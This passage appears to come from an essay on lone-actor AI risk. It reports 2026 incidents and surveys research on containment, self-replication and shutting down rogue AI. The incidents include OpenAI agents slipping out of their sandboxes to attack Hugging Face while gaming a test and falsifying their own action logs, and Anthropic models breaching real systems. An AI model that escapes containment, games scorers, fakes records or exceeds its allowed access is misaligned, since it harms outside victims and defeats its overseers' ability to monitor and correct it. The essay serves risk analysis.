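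Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States). It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days later. On September 10, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Government staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, three months after the breach.

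The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But nobody knew about the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found the breach only because a July break-in by its agents at another company, Hugging Face, led it to review billions of old test and training runs.

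OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using roughly 7,000 chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

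Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI supports (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it couldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when apparently nobody knew enough to make a report.

A lone actor would probably do worse on every count. OpenAI had detailed records, a security team and a strong reason to look. A person at home may keep no records, has nobody to review them, and might not report a crime by their own system. Detection would then depend on the victim, and in the OpenAI case the victim noticed nothing. But the portal was an old system and the intruder did little damage. The Australian authorities would have had a better chance of noticing a more destructive attack, or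 one on a better-defended target.

### Whether there would be any warning

If AI improves gradually, as Christiano expects, weaker systems should cause smaller accidents first. The Medicare breach fits that expectation. But a small accident can serve as a warning only if someone finds out about it, and the breach fits less well with the writer Kevin Kelly's hope, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, that there would be "tons of scrutiny" of what AI does and that people would correct any mistakes.

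Byrnes, by contrast, expects very little warning, because his hypothetical method would look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, more moderately thinks that many of the risks haven't emerged yet but could do so quickly, because AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it used to have. If he is right, developers need to prepare tests and safeguards before they see the danger, which is the purpose of his tripwires.

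Bostrom worries that a dangerous system might hide the warning signs. A system with goals its makers wouldn't like has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to resist them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it is safe. It might also fail ability tests on purpose. But a system would have to be quite capable to deceive people well, and there may be a period when systems attempt it and get caught.

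*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that early signs of a dangerous system have already appeared. Its example is a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, so the post concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to in 2020. A company could fairly answer that it has learned more since then and that the behaviour is less dangerous in today's models than it once sounded, though it could give the same answer to almost any warning sign.

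If a lone actor's system went through a similar period of clumsy deception, it would happen in private. The builder might mistake the behaviour for an ordinary bug and train the system until it stopped, which could remove the visible sign without removing the cause. The best warning for everyone else would probably come from the large companies. Someone who modifies published models is usually months behind these companies, so they should see a dangerous ability first, and governments could respond by protecting weights and restricting chips. That warning wouldn't come if the lone actor was using a method the companies had never tried.

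## Keeping a dangerous system cut off from the world

A tripwire helps only if the builder can still stop the system when the tripwire goes off. Containment is meant to keep that possible by limiting how the system can affect anything outside the machine it runs on. Some writers call this boxing or confinement. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three words for the same thing.

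### Which channels to close

A strict builder would cut the system off not only from the internet but also from other computers on the same network, any equipment it could control, and outside sources of software, leaving only a keyboard and a screen. The system could still calculate indefinitely and answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this arrangement in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They used the name Oracle AI for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this would be hard to control.

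A confined system still affects the world as soon as somebody acts on its answers. An owner who asks for a drug or a piece of code and uses it without being able to check it has partly undone the confinement. A stricter owner could allow only yes-or-no answers, but every channel the owner closes makes the system less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 2^20 possibilities, or about a million, so a chemist could use them to find the best compound in a long list. They contain only 20 bits, while a one-megabyte program has about 8 million, so the system couldn't pass out a copy of itself that way, but it couldn't give the chemist a design for a new compound either.

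The person who reads the answers might also let the system out. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge compared a confined AI to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and would eventually give them advice that happened to set the prisoner free. Yudkowsky tested this idea in 2002 with a role-playing game in which he played the AI and tried, using only text, to persuade an opponent to let him out. He won the first two games, then one of three more played for larger stakes. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge why the losers gave in. His opponents also knew that no real AI would escape.

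Babcock and colleagues had the more practical aim of giving researchers reliable containment software for AI programs at every level of ability. Most of these programs are far from superintelligent.

### A proof about harmful programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a mathematical reason for pessimism about containment. It argues that no general procedure can examine every program before it runs and always decide correctly whether the program will harm people. Anyone who had such a procedure could use it to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

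The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a procedure called Halts always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes another program, uses Halts to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

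The argument about harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always decides correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, where T is a pure calculation that can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and is harmless if T runs forever.
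5. Apply Harm to the new program, without running it. The answer reveals whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that strict containment would require simulating such a machine, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

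### What the proof leaves possible

The result is correct but much weaker than the paper's title. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every program. People can still verify particular programs, and can easily see that a program which adds two numbers and stops is harmless. A cautious inspector could approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. The inspector would reject some harmless programs, but would never approve a harmful one if the proofs were sound.

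The theorem also applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^n possible states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. So the halting problem is solvable for real computers, but only in principle. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 640 billion bits, which allows 2^(640 billion) possible states, far too many to check.

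As applied to containment, the argument is weakest at its third step, where the new program does something harmful, because that step assumes the program can do harm. If the computer isn't connected to anything, the harmful instruction has no effect, and nobody needs to predict whether the program will reach it. The remaining risk is the person who reads the output, and the halting problem has no bearing on what that person does.

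A lone actor would have to rely on denying the system access to the outside world, because verification isn't realistic for the kind of system they would probably build. Nobody can currently prove much about what a neural network with billions of parameters will do, because such networks are too large and too poorly understood. Turing's proof that some questions about programs are undecidable has little to do with this limit.

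### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone. But OpenAI had left a narrow channel open so that they could install ordinary software, and some agents used it to contact each other and reach the internet.

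According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

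The agents were only trying to pass a test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join.

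METR's inquiry had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13, and relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The researchers found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained successful falsifications, all small. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to supervise a system.

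OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet and use a message board during training. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents got into Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until July 19. By the end of that day, the agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

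Hugging Face did better, noticing the intrusion within days and announcing it on July 16. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's monitoring used language models to sort important signals from routine ones, and that the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

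OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own servers. Luck may also have helped. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know. OpenAI began stopping the tests a week later. It shut down and encrypted the model that led the attack, and introduced stricter controls that slow its research.

The agents had been running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

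### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. The models didn't need to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided it had left the internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no connection.

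In the most damaging case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. One incident dated from April, and US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

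In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed because some of the records weren't in the set it searched. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that everything around them was a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The model that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its task, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Vinge's problem also arose in a milder form, with a program as the jailer. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the original incident,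 because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It now wants every hacking test to run by default in a sealed sandbox with no internet access, with testers checking the seal before each test and monitoring the run live. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

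### One person with the same problem

If OpenAI and Anthropic can't reliably contain their agents, an amateur with far less staff and money may have no chance of containing one. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models to study one week of one incident. Anthropic's mistake, leaving open a connection that everyone believed was closed, is also the kind a tired person working alone would make.

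A lone actor with a server at home can unplug the network cable. This is very awkward for a large laboratory, because it runs thousands of experiments on shared machines and its agents need software from elsewhere. That person could copy the software and data onto the server in advance, remove any wireless hardware and use a screen in the same room. This wouldn't work on a rented server, which the customer can reach only over a network.

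A lone actor also runs far fewer experiments. The six runs Anthropic found in July were about one in every 23,500. At that rate, someone who did 500 runs would have about a 2% chance of an incident. The real chance could be far higher for a more capable system, or for a person who never checked whether the connection was closed. It could also be much lower, since the companies had asked their models to hack.

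These incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence, because the systems were far less capable and apparently none was trying to escape permanently. But they do count against assuming, as a careless builder might, that a system with a small, harmless goal will stay where it is. OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes to get a better score. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so similar agents may run on private machines too.

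The companies and one of their victims eventually found out what had happened, and OpenAI could switch off the agents because they were still running on its own computers. A home-made system that attacked Hugging Face would face the same defences. But there might be nobody watching the computers it ran on, and if it had copied itself elsewhere, switching off the original would not stop the copies.

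### Whether the builder would use it

Early papers on containment focused mostly on whether it could work and less on whether people would keep using it. A malicious builder might contain the system only until it is ready, if at all.

A careless builder who sees no danger will find containment a nuisance. An isolated agent can't search the web, download a missing program or send an email, which are some of the main reasons for having one. Even OpenAI accepted slower research only after its agents had attacked another company. A hobbyist who hasn't had such an incident will probably give the agent whatever access it needs to finish the job.

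The owner of a dangerous system would have to keep it isolated for as long as it exists. Suppose, for illustration, that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner connects it to the internet, perhaps to save an hour's work. The chance of this happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.999^1,095, or about two in three. The temptation would also grow as the system improved, because the owner can't make money from its inventions without letting some of its output leave isolation. And if the system is a modified copy of a published model, other people can run the original however they like.

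Companies can impose containment on people who depend on them. Anthropic, for example, has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new rules, and it can withhold the models from any that refuse. Nobody has that power over a person who owns the hardware and the weights. The makers of popular tools for running AI agents could help by blocking internet access unless the user allows it, which would give a careless builder some containment without any effort. Babcock and colleagues' plan for ready-made software takes a similar approach. Such containment would last only until the agent needed something from outside and the user granted access.

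## What a released system would need to keep running

Besides chips, electricity and money, a released system needs online accounts, repairs and probably some human help, each of which someone could refuse to provide.

| What the system needs | Who can refuse it or take it away | When that may not work |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cloud companies, data centres and private owners of chips | The owner wants the system to run, or doesn't know it is there |
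| Electricity | Electricity companies and landlords | The owner has solar panels or a generator, or nobody knows which building to cut off |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | A person holds the money for the system |
| Accounts | Cloud, email and phone companies, and websites | The system uses a real person's identity |
| Maintenance | Technicians and suppliers of parts | The system has working copies elsewhere |
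| Human help | The helpers themselves, and the police | The helpers don't know whom they are working for |

A malicious builder who wants the system to survive can provide most of what it needs. They can keep it on their own server, pay the electricity bill and open accounts in their own name, and no company has a reason to object until the system does something that can be traced to the builder. A careless builder would presumably shut the system down on learning what it was doing, so the system would have to find other hardware before then.

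Running costs depend mostly on the size of the model. One of the largest open models needs two servers, which rent for about $260,000 to $310,000 a year, so the system would have to bring in more than $700 a day, legally or illegally, to cover the rent. A small model on a gaming computer that draws half a kilowatt uses only about $650 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a model that small is currently much less capable of keeping itself running.

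Such a system seems more likely to survive than to grow. A few copies on private servers might last for years, but a million agents would need many advanced chips, and a larger operation would be easier to notice. Police struggle to prevent online fraud, but a cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a suspicious customer. Governments that took the threat seriously would also guard new chips more closely, leaving the system with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Getting rid of every copy is much harder than limiting the system's growth, because weights on a portable drive need no electricity or money, and anyone who finds the drive can start the system again.

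### What AISI's replication tests measured

METR published an early analysis of this threat, "The Rogue Replication Threat Model", in November 2024. Drawing on that analysis, Barnett describes systems that might get computing power for themselves, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. Barnett adds that some such systems could spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. A threat model describes how something could go wrong, so it can't show whether any existing system has these abilities.

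AISI has tested models for the skills that a self-copying system would need, using a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20, which cover getting a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

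AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The test tasks are simpler than the real ones, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The tests also measure whether a model can do something, not whether it would try. AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

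An average of 60% can hide one very weak stage. Suppose a model succeeds at four stages 95%, 90%, 40% and 15% of the time (invented figures). The average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is only about 5%. Twenty independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 65%. Even fairly poor detection can make a large difference. If each failed attempt had a one in ten chance of getting the system caught and stopped, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 35%, however long it kept trying.

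The tests are less informative about a system whose maker wants to help it. RepliBench measures what a model can do by itself, but a person with ordinary computing skills could take over the later stages, where models did worst. Someone who owns a server can install the model on it and leave it running.

### Results since summer 2025

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) counted a model as self-replicating only if it created a working copy of itself without human help, and if the copying persisted and worked in different computing environments. They tested open and closed models and found "significant obstacles", including trouble keeping track of earlier context and making decisions when several agents worked together.

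In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported a more direct test in which it told models on a closed network to break into another computer and set up copies of themselves there. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some succeeded, copying both the weights and the software that turns a model into an agent. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

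Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved, thought this was probably the first time an AI model had done this, but he was much less alarmed. He pointed out that ordinary malicious software has copied itself for decades, and that Palisade had planted the weaknesses the models exploited. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous. Another security expert, Michał Woźniak, saw no realistic danger yet to well-protected company networks or banks, according to Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026).

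O'Reilly's point about size is good but doesn't apply everywhere. On a one-gigabit connection, 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes to send. That should stand out in an office that mostly sends emails and documents, if somebody is monitoring the network. But a large video game can be the same size, so a household's internet provider would have little reason to notice. A system that rents a server can also download a published model as any customer would, without breaking into anything.

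AISI had a similar incident on its own network. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Like OpenAI in July, it still controlled the computers its agents were running on.

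In October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI models were close to being able to copy themselves onto new hardware and keep running without a person. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, reports that the warning covers small devices outside data centres. This is a forecast from a company that makes such models, and it doesn't show that any model has survived on its own. But it is a reason not to rely much on AISI's summer 2025 results, which are now more than a year old. If capable models can eventually run on small devices, cloud companies will also be much less able to stop them by refusing to host them.

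### ChaosGPT and other agents that people have let loose

People sometimes release agents before they are safe or even competent. In April 2023, an anonymous person set up ChaosGPT using Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. Its assigned goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted its plans on Twitter. Twitter suspended the account. OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT by cutting off access to the model it ran on.

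ChaosGPT showed that somebody would give an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity, and it appeared within weeks of the tools becoming available. It was presumably a joke or a stunt, and it was far too weak to hurt anyone.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey put on X in 2024, had more success at finding helpers. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a cryptocurrency it promoted was soon worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ayrey remained in charge of the project. The episode suggests that some people will give an AI system money for fun or in the hope of a profit, so the system wouldn't necessarily have to steal or deceive anyone to get funds.

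Qubit reports that in February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network that was at first only for AI agents, founded religions and began plotting against human control. The plotting doesn't seem to have led to anything. People had set up these agents and could switch them off, and it is hard to know how much of the talk came from the agents' instructions. Qubit also reports that in March, Rome, an AI system belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba, got out of its environment and mined cryptocurrency on outside servers, though nobody had released it on purpose.

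No agent in these cases is publicly known to have kept running after its owners and the companies it relied on wanted it to stop. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that stayed hidden wouldn't be among these cases.

### Vermeer's three ways of shutting down a rogue AI

If investigators know where a system is running, they can cut the power to the building or disconnect the system from the network. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, leaves out such local measures. It considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens people everywhere. Vermeer examines three things the United States might conceivably do quickly and without other countries' help.

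The most drastic way to shut down a released system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Each pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

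Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside tenfold, and the large data centres that would be the main targets may have good shielding. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it too, and losing it might leave them less able to fight back than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

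Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though it would still disrupt banking, public safety and much else. One approach is to disable the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States, so this may be the most practical way to do it. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the directory exists mainly for human convenience, and a capable AI could store the numerical addresses it needed.

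Another approach is for the largest network companies to stop directing traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller networks. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but not all. Any internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal from every infected machine without using the internet.

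The third option is to use other software against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power it needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work, partly because a hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to use whatever hardware it could find. But nobody has built them for this purpose, and they might get out of control themselves. Restrictions that kept a hunter under control could also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system.

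Vermeer suggests governments might combine the options, perhaps starting with the hunting software and keeping the nuclear explosions as a last resort. But he concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had already spread worldwide, so governments should focus on prevention and plan with other countries in advance.

This pessimism doesn't apply to every released system. Vermeer considers only options that one country could carry out at short notice, and he says other responses would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. A lone actor's system might start on one or two servers, and police with a warrant could then do more to stop it than 150 nuclear explosions could, provided they knew where to go. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants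 played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It found that working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need.

### Whether it could manage without people

How much hardware a system needs largely determines whether shutting it down is realistic. A system that needs large servers can run in relatively few places, and authorities could concentrate on those. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system could run on one gaming chip, it could still run on millions of household computers even if authorities cut the power to every data centre.

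Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects that almost as soon as human-level AI exists, some of it will be able to survive indefinitely without humans. He is answering an old objection that an AI with long-term goals would have good reason to keep people alive, because if it wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories it needs to survive.

Byrnes believes that AI systems could kill everyone after very little preparation and then rebuild what they needed. He estimates that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of systems, each as capable and as fast as a person. He also expects these systems to learn to control robots easily, since a person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. He mentions a slower alternative, in which the AI gains power first, waits a few decades while people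 go on building chips and robots, and turns on them only when it no longer needs them.

The chips might last long enough. If the AI had 200 million of them and 10% failed each year without replacement (both figures are invented), about 24 million would still work after 20 years. Electricity would be a problem much sooner. Gas and coal power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and grids need people to repair lines and balance supply and demand. A system that needs little hardware would therefore have an advantage. A roof with solar panels that produce 0.8 kilowatts on average can power one gaming computer, with batteries for the night. The two servers that today's largest open models need would take about 25 such roofs.

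Rebuilding the chip industry would be far harder than keeping old chips running. Chip factories depend on machines and materials from many specialised suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Most industrial robots today are fixed in place and do a narrow range of jobs, so even a brilliant AI could do little physical work at first. It might use the robots it had to build better ones, as Byrnes supposes, but nobody knows how long that would take or whether the power would last until then. Vermeer's study doesn't help settle this, because it assumes that the AI can function without human maintainers.

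If the objection is right, the system needs human workers for years, which gives them some power over it, but that power is hard to use. Workers at a power station can't cut off electricity to one program without also cutting off the homes and hospitals on the same lines, and a technician who repairs a server may not know what is running on it. The system could also pay people, deceive them or threaten them.

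The objection also depends on the system wanting to survive. Byrnes accepts that an AI could be willing to destroy itself along with humanity, though he thinks such an AI is less likely than one whose long-term goals require it to survive. A builder who wanted everyone dead could try to create an AI willing to destroy itself, and it would only have to keep running until it had killed everyone.

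## Whether better-equipped actors would stop it

A system that has escaped and can keep itself running still has to overcome governments and companies, many of which have their own AI systems and far more money and chips than its maker had. Critics of the lone-actor scenario expect this barrier to hold even if all the others fail, because large organisations would have had comparable systems first and used the time to prepare.

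### How much a head start is worth

In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Asya Bergal worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AI before anyone can build safe AI. Large organisations made most of the progress in machine learning, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could stop a determined thief from stealing their software. They also had a reason to keep publishing, since secrecy makes it harder to recruit talented people. If individuals then got much more computing power, and unsafe AI was much easier to build than safe AI, the danger could arrive suddenly.

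Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind Plan A, replied that a few actors would build such AI earlier. If so, by the time a lone actor succeeded, those few would either have caused a catastrophe themselves or have had some time to learn how to prevent one.

Both sides have been right so far. The largest companies reach new capabilities first, but open-weight models follow within about four to seven months.

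The value of better equipment depends on how quickly defenders can use it. As an invented example, suppose a company's AI finds a flaw in software that runs on a billion devices, and each month half of the devices still vulnerable get the fix. After four months, 62.5 million devices remain vulnerable, and after seven months about 8 million. That is too few for a rogue system that had to seize most of the world's computers, but more than enough for one that needed only a few thousand to hide on.

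Even with the same software as the lone actor, a large company has much more hardware to run it on. Colossus 2 has the computing power of nearly 190,000 eight-chip servers. That is an enormous advantage in tasks where more computing improves the results, such as searching code for flaws or watching a network for intruders. It helps much less if the defenders have to stop every attempt.

The defenders also need a system they can trust. A company whose own agents have just broken into Hugging Face may reasonably hesitate to put similar agents in charge of defending a power grid. Bergal mentions a second scenario, in which safe AI comes first but isn't good enough at defence to protect anyone from the unsafe AI that soon follows. And if Byrnes is right about where the decisive method will come from, the defenders may have no head start.

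### Restricting access or preparing for harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that society should rely less on restricting access to powerful AI and more on being able to cope with its harms. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They consider such policies very hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and governments would need increasingly harsh measures as training got cheaper.

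Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation is fragile. A country that relies on it may neglect its other defences, and then one leaked model can do a lot of damage. If only a few companies may build models, most products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one will affect every product built on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

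Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Early-warning systems, AI tools for people who defend software, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help however AI turns out. Open models and competition between developers would help if AI is an ordinary technology, but they admit that such policies "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They would pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

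Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their best example is the automatic tools that for years have found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who could examine their own systems more closely than an attacker could. Defenders fared much worse on the early internet, when a 15-year-old could take down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either, and they worry about schools, hospitals and small government agencies. But they estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of a new ability by a few months at most, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo the restrictions.

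Against a lone actor, resilience has an advantage over chip registers and identity checks because it works even if nobody finds the builder. The weakness of the argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there would be a rogue superintelligence to resist. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong goals does enormous damage, as a speculative risk, meaning one whose true probability may be zero. One of their reasons is that organisations try a system in minor roles before they trust it with important ones, so a system that followed orders too literally would fail early and be dropped. This describes banks and hospitals well, but someone working at home can give a system full access to the internet without testing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in the 2026 essay that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

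Better-defended software and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would presumably slow even a superintelligence, but no one knows by how much. Governments also may not pay for them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that such resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

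Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most general argument that strong defenders might not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example changes one fact of history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, but in the example anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

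Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. Confiscating the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been hopeless. Sooner or later, people would have started to destroy cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Even with thousands of these bombs, the great powers could not have protected a city from someone who had one.

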